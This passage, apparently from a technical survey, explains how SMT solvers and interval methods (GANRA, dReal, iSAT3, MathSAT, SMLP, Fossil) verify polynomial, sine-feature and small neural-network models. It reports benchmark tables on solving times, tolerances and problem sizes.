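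Because of the tolerance, a point where the total reaches zero is only a candidate solution. GANRA checks inequalities directly. If there are equations, it uses Z3 to search for an exact solution in a small region around the candidate. A query f(x) < t over a box contains no equations once the features are written out, so checking a candidate takes one exact evaluation of the model.

To use the GPU well, the program has to group similar operations, such as all the multiplications at one stage, and run them together. Brix and colleagues wrote grouped code by hand and also had OpenAI's o1-preview language model write it from two example problems. Errors in the generated code can waste time but can't produce a false solution, because GANRA checks every candidate against the original conditions.

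The tests used two sets of problems. In the 45 Kissing problems, the task is to find points on a sphere that are all at least 1 apart. In the 120 selected Sturm-MBO problems, the task is to find positive values at which a long polynomial equals zero.

| Solver | Kissing: solutions found | Kissing: average time | Sturm-MBO: solutions found | Sturm-MBO: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 34 | 38.0 s | 1 | – |
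| cvc5 | 16 | – | 0 | – |
| UGOTNL | 27 | – | 10 | 139.1 s |
| NRAgo | 39 | 24.7 s | 6 | – |
| GANRA, hand-written code | 40 | 9.1 s | 57 | 14.9 s |
| GANRA, generated code | 40 | 9.6 s | 38 | 35.9 s |

UGOTNL and NRAgo are earlier solvers that also use gradient descent. The average times cover only problems that all the timed solvers could solve, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Without grouped operations, GANRA found 39 and 10 solutions, so on Sturm-MBO most of the gain came from the grouping. GANRA also had an easier task on that set because it searched for one point where the polynomial is positive and one where it is negative, which guarantees a root between them, rather than for an exact root. The other solvers did slightly worse when given the problems in this form.

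GANRA can find a counterexample, but it can't prove that none exists. In the disc example, with the tolerance set to zero, the function to minimise is

max(x² + y² − 1, 0) + max(1 − x·y, 0).

Its lowest value is 0.5, at x = y ≈ ±0.71. Gradient descent will settle near one of these points from almost any start, and GANRA then runs until it times out, as it also does on satisfiable problems that are too hard for it. Brix and colleagues recommend running GANRA alongside a complete solver. In verification, GANRA would look for a failure while the complete solver tries to prove that none exists.

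### Results from the SMT competition

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, has a QF_NRA division for polynomial problems. In SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024), solvers had 20 minutes for each of 3,104 problems. Z3-alpha, a variant of Z3, solved 2,813, cvc5 solved 2,788 and Yices2 solved 2,693. Z3-alpha gave more "sat" answers than cvc5 (1,418 against 1,360), while cvc5 gave more "unsat" answers (1,428 against 1,395). For a verifier, Z3-alpha was therefore slightly better at finding counterexamples and cvc5 at proving requirements. Yices2 ranked first for answers within 24 seconds.

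Another track requires a solver to return satisfying values along with the answer "sat". According to SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_NRA logic in the Model Validation Track* (2025), SMT-RAT won after solving 2,090 of 2,777 problems, ahead of cvc5 with 2,017. Yices2 solved 2,105 but had an error score of 435, while SMT-RAT and cvc5 had error scores of 0. SMT-RAT solved 2,024 problems within 24 seconds and cvc5 solved 2,000, so extending the limit to 20 minutes added only 66 and 17, respectively.

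In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_NRA division* for 2016, Yices2 left 226 of 10,245 problems unsolved, while CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, left 7,551. CVC4 later gained incremental linearisation, and cvc5 added algebraic coverings. By 2024, cvc5 had overtaken Yices2 and produced the most "unsat" answers in the division. The sets of problems differ from year to year, so the results aren't directly comparable.

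## Interval methods for sine, exponential and other transcendental features

Exact algebraic methods can't handle a model with even one sine or Gaussian feature, because these functions are transcendental, meaning that no polynomial equation relates their input to their output. Interval methods can handle them almost as easily as polynomials, because they only need bounds on a feature's value over a range of inputs, and those bounds are easy to compute for a sine or an exponential. Interval methods can prove that no counterexample exists, but when they don't, the result usually means only that the model comes within a chosen tolerance of violating its requirement.

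### Calculating with intervals

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the products ac, ad, bc and bd.

The exponential always increases, so its minimum and maximum on an interval are its values at the two ends. For the sine, the solver also has to check whether the interval contains a peak or a trough. A Gaussian bump with centre 0.5 and width 0.5, exp(−(x − 0.5)²/0.25), can be bounded one operation at a time. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], its square in [0, 0.25], the square divided by 0.25 in [0, 1], and the bump between about 0.368 and 1.

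Computers store the ends of intervals as floating-point numbers, which are slightly inexact. A program can therefore round every lower end down and every upper end up, so that the computed interval always contains the true values.

To verify a model f, the program evaluates f over a box of inputs. If the resulting interval lies entirely at or above the required minimum, the box contains no counterexample.

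### The dependency problem

In the small example, a counterexample would be an x between 0 and 1 with x² − x + 0.3 < 0. Interval arithmetic bounds the expression by [0, 1] − [0, 1] + 0.3 = [−0.7, 1.3], but its actual range is [0.05, 0.3]. The −0.7 comes from combining x² = 0 with x = 1, the same impossible pair that caused the false alarm in linear programming.

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently, which is called the dependency problem. For example, x − x evaluates to [−1, 1] when x lies in [1, 2] (*Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables*, 2022). *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) states a 1966 theorem by Ramon Moore that the computed range is exact, apart from rounding, if the function is continuous and each variable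 occurs at most once.

Most basis functions meet this condition on their own, but a weighted sum of them usually doesn't. With six core inputs and all 83 monomials up to degree three, each input occurs in 28 monomials. The three-feature collision model contains x1 twice, once directly and once inside a sine. If the two weights were 1 and −1, this part of the model would be x1 − sin(x1), which stays between 0 and 0.004 in the collision box. Interval arithmetic gives roughly −0.283 to 0.287, about 145 times as wide as the true range.

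Splitting the box helps because it narrows the ranges. Several techniques reduce the number of pieces needed. The table shows how many pieces each technique needs to prove x² − x + 0.3 > 0 for x between 0 and 1, if the program halves every piece on which the proof fails.

| Technique | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Plain interval evaluation | 15 |
| Mean value form | 4 |
| Monotonicity check | 2 |
| Rewriting as (x − 0.5)² + 0.05 | 1 |

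The mean value form adds the function's exact value at the midpoint m of a piece to the product of the intervals for the slope and x − m. As *On Dense Tetrahedra in Binary Sphere Packings* (2025) explains, the slope's interval may be wide, but multiplying it by x − m shrinks its effect as the pieces get smaller. On wide pieces, the form may therefore be no better than plain evaluation.

The monotonicity check uses the sign of the slope, 2x − 1. The slope is never positive between 0 and 0.5, so the lowest value on that piece is at 0.5, and the program only has to evaluate the function there. The other half works the same way.

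Rewriting gives the best result here because it leaves only one occurrence of x. The sphere-packing paper recommends keeping the number of occurrences low, but that is not always easy. The polynomials in one of its calculations contain 18,343 variable occurrences over nine cases. A fitted sum of sines and products can rarely be rewritten so that each input occurs only once.

Splitting alone may not be enough when a requirement holds with no margin. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) gives the example 2x ≥ x for x between 0 and 1. On a piece from 0 to w, interval arithmetic puts 2x − x between −w and 2w, so the lower bound stays negative however small w is. Simplifying 2x − x to x solves the problem.

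### Pruning and splitting boxes

Interval constraint propagation (ICP) also uses the constraints to shrink boxes, which is called pruning. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) gives the example x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y were between 2 and 4, x − y² would be between −15 and −2 and could not be zero. The solver can therefore narrow y to [0, 2] without losing a solution.

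Their version of ICP alternates between pruning and splitting:

1. Put the whole input region on a list of boxes.
2. Take a box from the list and prune it with each constraint in turn until nothing changes.
3. If nothing is left of the box, discard it.
4. If a box is left and has a side of length ε or more, split it along that side and put both parts on the list.
5. If every side is shorter than ε, stop and report a possible solution.
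6. If the list is empty, report that there is no solution.

The constraint in the small example is x² − x + 0.3 ≤ 0. Solvers of this kind usually treat "<" as "≤", which can only add solutions. Rearranging the constraint gives x ≥ 0.3 + x², which raises the lower bound on x, and x ≤ √(x − 0.3), which lowers the upper bound. Starting from bounds of 0 and 1, the solver puts the current lower bound into the first formula and the current upper bound into the second.

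| Round | New lower bound | New upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.658 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.598 |
| 5 | 0.554 | 0.546 |

After five rounds the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so no x is left and the requirement f(x) ≥ 0.2 holds. The solver never had to split the interval. Pruning still treats the two occurrences of x separately, but each round starts from a narrower range than the last.

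Pruning takes longer when the margin is small. For the tighter requirement f(x) ≥ 0.25, five rounds leave the interval from 0.388 to 0.666. Both bounds move towards 0.5 more and more slowly, and would need about 2,000 rounds to come within 0.001 of each other. They never cross, because x = 0.5 satisfies x² − x + 0.25 ≤ 0.

In the collision task, halving each of the five varying inputs twice produces 1,024 boxes, so the amount of work depends largely on how many of them pruning can remove early.

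### Three conditions for a pruning step

Gao and colleagues set three conditions for pruning and show what goes wrong without each of them.

- **The new box must lie inside the old one.** Otherwise a pruning step could keep returning the original box, and the loop would never end.
- **If anything is left, interval evaluation over the new box must allow the constraint to hold.** Take x² + 1 = 0 with x between −1 and 1. A faulty step could reduce this range to the single point x = 1. The loop would then report a possible solution, although x² + 1 equals 2 there.
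- **Pruning must keep every true solution.** A step that always returned an empty box would "prove" every requirement.

Only the last condition is needed for the proofs to be valid. The other two ensure that the loop finishes and that a reported solution is at least approximately right.

The second condition is weaker than it looks, because interval arithmetic can overestimate ranges. The expression 100x − 100x + 1 always equals 1, but over an interval of width 0.02 its computed range is [−1, 3], which includes zero. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) replaces this condition with an explicit error bound. If the remaining box is smaller than ε, every point in it must satisfy the constraint to within some fixed multiple of ε.

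### What "unsat" and "δ-sat" mean

When the loop ends with a tiny box, it has not found an exact solution. Gao and colleagues make this answer precise with a tolerance δ, a positive number that the user chooses. The δ-weakening of a formula relaxes each condition by δ. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues spell out the rules for a term t:

| Original condition | Weakened condition |
|---|---|
| t < 0 | t < δ |
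| t ≥ 0 | t ≥ −δ |
| t = 0 | −δ ≤ t ≤ δ |
| t ≠ 0 | always true |

A solver is δ-complete if it always finishes with one of two correct answers:

- **unsat:** the original formula has no solution.
- **δ-sat:** the weakened formula has a solution.

Every solution of the original formula also satisfies the weakened one. If only the weakened formula has a solution, the solver may correctly return either "unsat" or "δ-sat". For a counterexample query, "unsat" therefore proves the requirement without any approximation, while "δ-sat" leaves open whether the model violates it.

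In the small example, the query f(x) < 0.2 becomes f(x) < 0.2 + δ. Since f never drops below 0.25, the margin is 0.05. If δ is below 0.05, the weakened query has no solution and the solver must answer "unsat". If δ is larger than 0.05, x = 0.5 solves the weakened query, so the solver may answer "δ-sat" even though the requirement holds.

If the requirement is f(x) ≥ 0.25, the margin is zero, and x = 0.5 solves the weakened query for every δ. The definition would still permit "unsat", because the original query f(x) < 0.25 has no solution. But a solver that treats "<" as "≤" can't discard x = 0.5, so it always returns "δ-sat".

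The effect of δ also depends on how the user writes the formula. The SMT-LIB version of the small example has separate equations for the feature z = x² and for the weighted sum. Each equation has its own tolerance, so the total slack in the output is 3δ, and only a δ below about 0.017 guarantees "unsat". If every feature has its own equation, the slack is δ(2 + Σ|wk|), where the wk are the features' weights. With a weight of 100 on one feature, a tolerance of 0.001 can shift the output by more than 0.1. Writing the features directly into the final inequality avoids this.

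The solver may also relax the input limits. Gao and colleagues keep the input ranges exact, but Ehlers describes dReal as relaxing every comparison by δ. In the collision task, the second vehicle's speed must be at least 0.05. If the solver relaxes this limit by δ = 0.05, the vehicle can stand still, which the original question rules out.

### Why a tolerance makes the problem decidable

Exact queries with sines over unbounded inputs are undecidable. Gao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always return one of the two answers if the inputs are bounded and δ is positive. Their proof uses a grid and applies to any functions that a program can compute to arbitrary precision, including polynomials, sines and exponentials.

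Suppose the query is a list of equations g(x) = 0 that must all hold. Inequalities fit this form too, since g(x) ≥ 0 is the same as g(x) − v = 0 for some new variable v that is at least zero. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Choose a grid so fine that every input is close to a grid point, and no g changes by δ/4 or more between them.
2. Compute every g at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
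3. If all the computed values at some grid point are smaller than δ/2 in size, answer "δ-sat". The true values there are below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8, which is within the tolerance.
4. Otherwise, answer "unsat". At every grid point, some g has a computed value of at least δ/2 and so a true value of at least 3δ/8. Anywhere nearby, that g is still larger than 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8 in size, so it is not zero.

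The grid has too many points to be practical with several inputs, but the argument also shows that the problem is in NP for polynomials, sines and exponentials, because a program can check a proposed grid point in polynomial time. This holds if the inputs stay within a fixed range and the formulas nest functions only to a limited depth.

The problem is NP-complete because it can also encode any formula made of true-or-false statements. For example, each statement can be represented by a variable that must be 0 (false) or 1 (true). If δ is below 0.5, no value is within δ of both 0 and 1, so the tolerance can't make a statement count as both true and false.

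Both restrictions are necessary in general. In their companion paper, Gao and colleagues show that the problem is undecidable for computable functions if either the input bounds or the tolerance is missing.

### Following up a δ-sat answer

When dReal answers "δ-sat", it also returns a small box, which gives an interval for each variable. For the equation sin(x) + cos(y) = z, with all three variables between 0 and 10, one run returned intervals less than 0.001 wide at x ≈ 1.247, y ≈ 8.929 and z ≈ 0.068.

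When a counterexample query returns a box, the user picks a point in it, checks that the point lies in the allowed region, and evaluates the model there with interval arithmetic. At a single point, this gives a very narrow interval. If the whole interval lies below the required limit, the point is a real counterexample. If not, other points may still violate the requirement, so the user should run the solver again with a smaller δ.

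Suppose the requirement is f(x) ≥ 0.3, which the small example violates between about x = 0.28 and x = 0.72. With δ = 0.1, the solver could return x = 0.2, where f is 0.34 and the requirement holds. With δ = 0.01, it can only return points between about 0.26 and 0.74, and more than nine tenths of that range are real counterexamples. Running an ordinary optimiser from the returned point to reduce f may find a real counterexample sooner than reducing δ.

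If the solver keeps returning "δ-sat" and no real counterexample turns up, the margin may be zero or too small to resolve. Gao and colleagues consider this useful to know because a physical system needs some margin to be safe, which is much the same reason Franek and colleagues give. But Gao and colleagues point out that it doesn't help someone trying to prove a mathematical theorem.

One workaround is to prove a slightly weaker requirement. If f(x) ≥ t holds, then f(x) ≥ t − 2δ holds with a margin of at least 2δ, so a δ-complete solver must confirm it when the query is a single inequality. In the small example, δ = 0.001 is enough to prove f(x) ≥ 0.248, but not f(x) ≥ 0.25.

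The solver by Gallego-Hernández and colleagues can reduce δ automatically. In one mode, the user fixes δ and the possible answers are "sat", "unsat" and "δ-sat". In the other, instead of returning "δ-sat", the solver reduces δ and restarts the search, keeping all the lemmas it has learned. It uses δ only for transcendental functions and handles polynomials with an exact algebraic method, so it doesn't need a margin for a purely polynomial model. It may run forever on models with transcendental features.

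### dReal and iSAT

dReal, the best-known δ-complete solver, pairs a SAT solver with ICP as the theory solver. It answers "δ-sat" as soon as ICP does so for one choice of conditions, and "unsat" only if ICP rules out every choice. dReal uses δ = 0.001 unless the user specifies another value.

People also use dReal to search for designs that meet a set of conditions. *Finding Photonics Circuits via δ-weakening SMT* (2025) reports that dReal sometimes returned an approximate region when standard solvers could not find an exact solution, and sometimes found a region much faster. An approximate answer is more useful in design, where the goal is to find a solution, than in verification, where the goal is to show that none exists.

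Kong and colleagues extended dReal to "exists-forall" problems, which involve finding an x that meets a condition for every y. For example, minimizing the output of a model f means finding an x with f(x) ≤ f(y) for all y. For each box of x values, dReal searches for a y that breaks the condition for some x in the box. It then fixes this y, leaving x as the only variable, and prunes the box as usual.

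The search for y has a tolerance too, so it could return a y that doesn't break the condition and is useless for pruning. dReal prevents this by searching for a larger violation than it needs. In the tests, it required a violation of 0.99δ and allowed an error of 0.98δ, so every y it found broke the condition by at least 0.01δ. An ordinary optimiser then adjusted y to increase the violation, which made the pruning more effective.

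This optimisation step reduced the running time on 21 of 24 standard minimisation problems, from 8.2 to 0.2 seconds in one case with four inputs. One of the other problems has 252,004 local minima, and dReal found the global minimum with or without the step.

The extension can also choose the weights of a basis-function model. In one test, Kong and colleagues wanted to prove that a pendulum with friction is stable. Such a proof needs a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is positive away from the resting point and decreases as the pendulum moves. They used the features x1·x2, x1² and x2², where x1 is the angle and x2 the speed, and had dReal search for three weights that satisfy both conditions everywhere in a ring around the resting point. The pendulum's motion involves sin(x1), so the problem is not polynomial. With δ = 0.05, dReal found weights in 44 seconds.

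In this setting, however, the desired answer is "δ-sat", which is approximate, so the weights may fail the original conditions by a small amount. An ordinary counterexample query can check these weights. If it returns "unsat", the weights meet the original conditions, because "unsat" is exact.

iSAT is an older family of solvers that integrates ICP more closely with the SAT search. It treats "x ≥ 3" as a decision in the same way as a truth value, and it can undo that decision after a conflict. Scheibler (2016), in *iSAT3 Manual*, uses the example x·y = 8 with x and y between 2 and 4. If the solver decides that x ≥ 3, it can deduce that y ≤ 8/3. If the range of some variable becomes empty, it goes back and tries the other part of the split.

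Two thresholds keep iSAT3 from running forever. It doesn't split intervals narrower than a minimum width, and it ignores new bounds that improve on the old ones by too little. It can answer "unsatisfiable", "satisfiable" or "candidate solution". The first two answers are exact, assuming the program has no bugs. A candidate solution is a box in which the solver found no contradiction at the chosen thresholds. Scheibler writes that there usually is a solution in the box or nearby, but this is weaker than "δ-sat", which limits how far the conditions can be violated. The manual recommends rerunning the solver with smaller thresholds if the candidate looks doubtful.

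Neither solver appears to be changing quickly. In October 2026, the newest dReal package for Python was still version 4.21.6.2, which has prebuilt files only for Python 3.11 and earlier, so users of newer Python versions have to build it from source. The iSAT3 project page offers versions up to 0.04 for research and evaluation only, so a company would need written permission to use iSAT3 in a product.

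## Measured limits of SMT solvers: inputs, precision and model size

In published tests, SMT solvers usually handle smooth models with two or three inputs in seconds or minutes. A model with nine inputs and sixteen smooth features can take more than an hour. The number of features is a poor guide to running time, which usually depends more on the number of core inputs, how often the formula repeats them, and the margin by which the requirement holds.

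### What drives the cost

In the worst case, an interval solver has to cover the whole input region with tiny boxes. If the five varying inputs of the collision task are scaled to ranges of length 1, this takes 10⁵ boxes with sides of 0.1, or 10¹⁰ with sides of 0.01. Halving the sides multiplies the count by 2⁵ = 32. The original ranges are only 0.07 to 0.8 wide, but covering them with boxes of side 0.01 still takes about 70 million boxes.

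The number of features grows differently. With n inputs, there are (n + d)!/(n!·d!) monomials up to degree d, including the constant. For the six inputs of the collision task this gives:

| Highest degree | Monomials | Monomials left after fixing x4 | Monomials that contain x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | 84 | 56 | 28 |
| 4 | 210 | 126 | 84 |

Each new input gives the solver another direction in which to split boxes, while a higher degree only adds terms to evaluate in each box. With six inputs, a full quartic model has 7.5 times as many terms as a full quadratic. A full quadratic in 20 inputs has 231 terms, only slightly more than the six-input quartic, but cutting every input's range into ten pieces gives 10²⁰ boxes for the quadratic and 10⁶ for the quartic. For a model with fifty sines of a single input, the solver still has only one range to split.

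Extra features do more harm when they repeat the same inputs, because the repetition worsens the dependency problem. Least squares can also assign large weights of opposite sign to two nearly identical features, such as x1 and sin(x1) in the collision box, and these weights multiply the overestimate.

The margin has an effect of its own. In the small example, plain interval evaluation with repeated halving needed 15 pieces to prove f(x) ≥ 0.2. Tighter requirements take more:

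| Requirement | Margin | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0.2 | 0.05 | 15 |
| f(x) ≥ 0.24 | 0.01 | 37 |
| f(x) ≥ 0.249 | 0.001 | 124 |

For a margin m, the proof works on a piece from a to a + w exactly when (a − 0.5)² + m > w. Pieces must be about as narrow as m near the minimum at 0.5, but can be wider further away. The zone that needs narrow pieces is roughly √m wide, so it requires on the order of √m/m = 1/√m pieces. With n inputs and a similar minimum in every direction, the estimate is (1/√m)ⁿ. Cutting the margin to a hundredth of its size then requires about ten times as many pieces for one input and 100,000 times as many for five.

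More accurate bounds, such as the mean value form, reduce this effect. Exact algebraic methods avoid it, but their running time grows even faster with the number of inputs.

### The collision task in dReal

Ehlers ran dReal on the collision task with tolerances δ from 0.4 down to 0.05, using one model with sine features and one without. He plotted the running times on an axis that extends to two hours. The slides don't list the exact basis functions, which makes the test hard to repeat.

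If the boxes have to shrink in proportion to δ, the three halvings from 0.4 to 0.05 multiply the worst-case number of boxes by 32³ = 32,768. The smallest tolerance, 0.05, is still fifty times dReal's default of 0.001.

How coarse such a δ is depends on what it applies to. An error of 0.05 hardly matters in the predicted distance, which can be in the hundreds. But if dReal also relaxes the input limits, δ = 0.4 lets x1 vary over a range almost four times as wide as intended.

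Ehlers concluded that the poor scaling was due to the difficulty of the verification problem, not to dReal. The NP-hardness results support him for the class of models as a whole, but a test of one solver can't show that these particular models would be hard for every method. On one query that Bak and colleagues tested, their refined interval method was about 800 times faster than dReal alone. Some of the running time in Ehlers's experiment may therefore have been due to dReal's method rather than the problem.

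### Early tests on smooth neural networks

A neural network with one hidden layer has the same form as a basis-function model once training is over. Its output is

f(x) = w0 + Σ wk·σ(ak·x + bk),

where each ak is a list of weights for the inputs and σ is a fixed curve, often the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The difference is that training also chose the numbers inside σ. Tests on small smooth networks are therefore useful evidence about basis-function models.

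*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) verified a network with six inputs and only three hidden neurons. The inputs were the joint angles of an industrial robot arm, and the network predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis. All the training positions lay within 0.35 m of the centre, and the network was never supposed to predict a position outside that range.

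The tool NeVer encloses the logistic curve in a chain of boxes of width p. Since the curve's slope is never more than 1/4, a height of p/4 is enough for each box to contain its part of the curve. HySAT, a predecessor of iSAT3, then searches for a counterexample in this simplified network. If the counterexample does not hold in the original network, NeVer divides p by 1.1 and tries again.

NeVer took one round and 0.79 seconds to prove that the output stays within ±0.6 m, and 11 rounds and 6.16 seconds to prove ±0.575 m. For ±0.55 m, it found a real counterexample after 12 rounds. The tightest limit it could prove was about 64% wider than the intended one, even though the median prediction error was only 2 cm.

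Pulina and Tacchella then measured the cost of precision by proving the easy limit of ±0.65 m with three different starting widths:

| Box width p | HySAT time | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 s | 599 | 2,501 |
| 0.05 | 30.26 s | 5,273 | 29,322 |
| 0.005 | 96,116 s (about 27 hours) | 50,774 | 443,400 |

The network, the requirement and the answer were the same each time. The coarsest boxes were already enough for the proof, so the extra precision was unnecessary. This is a good reason to start with a loose approximation and refine it only after a spurious counterexample, as incremental linearisation does.

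Pulina and Tacchella also used the false alarms to retrain the network. They took the input from one of them, computed the correct position with a simulator, and added this example to the 141 in the training set. The retrained network provably stayed within ±0.4 m, and a second added example lowered the limit to ±0.355 m. Adding one random example to the original data instead gave limits between ±0.47 m and ±0.6 m.

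Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, used iSAT3 on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They checked which states the system can reach after a given number of 20-millisecond steps, so the formula had to describe the motion of the cart and pole as well as the network. The motion alone added more than 400 constraints per step. Checking a simple property took 2 seconds for one step, 95 for two and 660 for three. At four steps, iSAT3 exceeded the 900-second limit.

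Much of this running time came from the way Scheibler and colleagues had written the formula. The solver stored every intermediate result as a variable and kept narrowing its range, although only five quantities per step mattered: the position and speed of the cart, the angle and angular speed of the pole, and the force on the cart. They therefore added routines that compute bounds for these five quantities directly. Three steps then took 0.4 seconds, and the number of variables fell from 187,804 to 361. Even 500 steps, or ten seconds of motion, took only 75 seconds. To keep rounding errors small enough over so many steps, the solver needed 1,024-bit precision.

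*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* later cited this work as evidence that networks with 26 nodes were already challenging. Some of that difficulty may have come from the physics of the cart and pole, which the solver also had to handle. Scheibler and colleagues tested a harder property only up to ten steps, and they considered safety verification unsolved.

### Four solvers on an electric motor

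Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested general-purpose solvers on networks trained on measurements from an electric motor. The networks used hinges, logistic functions or hyperbolic tangents to predict the torque and two temperatures from nine inputs, including voltages, currents and other temperatures. The solvers checked whether changing every input by at most ε could change an output by at least a given tolerance, either 0.1 or 1.

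Only MathSAT and cvc5 accept the two smooth functions. Within an hour per query, MathSAT solved 7 of the 60 queries about smooth networks and cvc5 solved none. All seven concerned logistic networks and the tolerance of 1:

| Hidden neurons | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 s | 1.9 s | 6.1 s |
| 32 | 1,474.8 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| 16, then 8 in a second layer | 209.4 s | 53.9 s | 796.1 s |
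| 64 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| 32, then 16 in a second layer | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

Doubling the neurons from 16 to 32 made the easiest query about 600 times slower, so the number of features matters here. But each feature depends on all nine inputs, so every added neuron also adds another occurrence of each input to the query.

MathSAT proved only very loose requirements. Guidotti and colleagues had scaled the data to between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1, so a change of 1 is at least half of an output's normal range. MathSAT failed even on the 16-neuron network when the tolerance was 0.1. It may have struggled to find counterexamples rather than proofs. On the networks built from hinges, every query with this tolerance had a counterexample, and solvers based on linearisation have also done poorly at finding solutions in other tests.

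The hinge networks show the effect of input region size more clearly, because MathSAT solved 29 of those 30 queries. For the network with 64 hinges and a tolerance of 1, its solving time rose as the region grew, from 0.07 seconds at ε = 0.001 to 8.4 seconds at ε = 0.01 and 2,891 seconds at ε = 0.1.

Newer solvers, such as the extension of Yices by Gallego-Hernández and colleagues, might do better on the smooth networks.

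### Polynomial models at Intel

Intel engineers configure hardware with the Symbolic Machine Learning Prover (SMLP), which Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024) describe in a paper of the same name. SMLP trains a polynomial, tree-based or neural model on samples from a real or simulated system, then passes the model to an SMT solver. In one application, the output measures the signal quality of a transmitter or receiver that connects to a peripheral device.

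SMLP distinguishes inputs, which the environment determines, from knobs, which engineers set during design. If the knobs already have values, checking a requirement is an ordinary counterexample query. SMLP can also search for knob values that meet the requirement for every input. It can restrict the search to stable values, for which the requirement still holds if the knobs are slightly off, for example from manufacturing variation. With a tolerance of 10%, if a knob is set to 4, the requirement has to hold for every knob value between 3.6 and 4.4.

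To find such values, SMLP uses one SMT query to find a candidate setting and another to search for a counterexample near it. If it finds a counterexample, it excludes the settings around that counterexample and continues. For optimisation, the user manual by Brauße and colleagues describes two accuracy parameters: ε limits how far the result may be from the model's true optimum, and a positive δ guarantees that the search ends.

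The best settings often lie where there are few training points, so the model may be wrong there. SMLP can sample the system again around the proposed setting and retrain the model before the next search, so the model has to be accurate only in regions that affect the answer.

Intel's applications have about 5 to 20 inputs and knobs in total. This range shows the size of problem for which engineers find SMLP useful, but not that SMLP can verify a high-degree polynomial in 20 inputs, because the 2024 paper gives no running times and one of the two earlier experiments it refers to used neural networks built from hinges. Brauße and colleagues note that specialised neural network verifiers scale to much larger problems, but most of them can accumulate rounding errors, which SMT solvers with exact arithmetic avoid.

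### Learned Lyapunov functions

Some of the most detailed measurements come from control engineering. To prove that a system settles at a resting point, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, like the one dReal found for the pendulum. If the state x changes at the rate g(x), then V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·g(x). A counterexample is any state, other than the resting point, where V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·g(x) ≥ 0.

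Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, alternated between training and verification. They trained V on sample points and had Z3 search the whole region for a counterexample. If Z3 found one, they added it to the samples, together with 20 random points nearby, and trained again. One test system was

ẋ = −x + x·y and ẏ = −y,

where the dots denote rates of change. The neurons squared their inputs, so V was a polynomial. Multiplying out a network with one hidden layer always gives A·x² + B·x·y + C·y², however many neurons it has. Two hidden layers give the five monomials of degree four. The following times are for proving stability within circles of different radii:

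| Hidden neurons | Monomials | Radius 10 | Radius 100 | Radius 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.06 s | 3.68 s | timeout |
| 50 | 3 | 1.63 s | 11.46 s | 12.01 s |
| 200 | 3 | 11.41 s | 119.40 s | 371.65 s |
| 5, then 2 | 5 | 0.56 s | timeout | timeout |
| 100, then 50 | 5 | 9.74 s | timeout | timeout |

A network with 200 neurons in one hidden layer succeeded where one with seven neurons in two layers failed, so a network's size is a poor guide to the difficulty of the polynomial it represents.

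These times include training, however, so a timeout can mean that the loop never found suitable weights. For 50 neurons and radius 500, verification took only 1.28 of the 12.01 seconds. Larger circles make training harder too. For example, V = x² + C·y² decreases everywhere in the circle only if C is greater than roughly a quarter of the squared radius, which is about 25 for radius 10 and 62,500 for radius 500.

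With three state variables, the solver's share of the time could be much larger. Abate and colleagues verified two such systems up to a radius of 1,000, considering only states with no negative values. Verification took 0.29 seconds for the system whose equations contain x·y² and 33.11 seconds for the one with x·y³, which was almost all of the total time in both cases.

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) present the tool Fossil 2.0 in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*. It applies the same loop to more kinds of requirement, such as proving that a system avoids an unsafe region, and it can learn a controller at the same time. It uses Z3 for polynomials and dReal for functions such as sines and exponentials. Edwards and colleagues ran each test ten times. The table shows selected results, with times averaged over the successful runs only.

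| State variables | What Fossil had to prove | Learned function | Total time | Spent on learning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | stability | quadratic | 0.16 s | 0.15 s | 100% |
| 3 | stability | quadratic | 2.22 s | 0.45 s | 100% |
| 3, with a learned controller | stability from a given starting region | quadratic | 39.08 s | 0.03 s | 100% |
| 2 | stability from a given starting region | squared hyperbolic tangents | 1.17 s | 0.02 s | 50% |
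| 3, with a learned controller | safety | hyperbolic tangents | 11.87 s | 2.50 s | 90% |
| 8 | safety | linear | 51.97 s | 32.75 s | 70% |

One system in the study had eight state variables, and the rest had two or three. The eight-variable system used a linear function, the simplest choice available, and still failed in three of ten runs. The slowest successful run in the study took 288 seconds, nearly all of it spent on verification, for a system with only three state variables.

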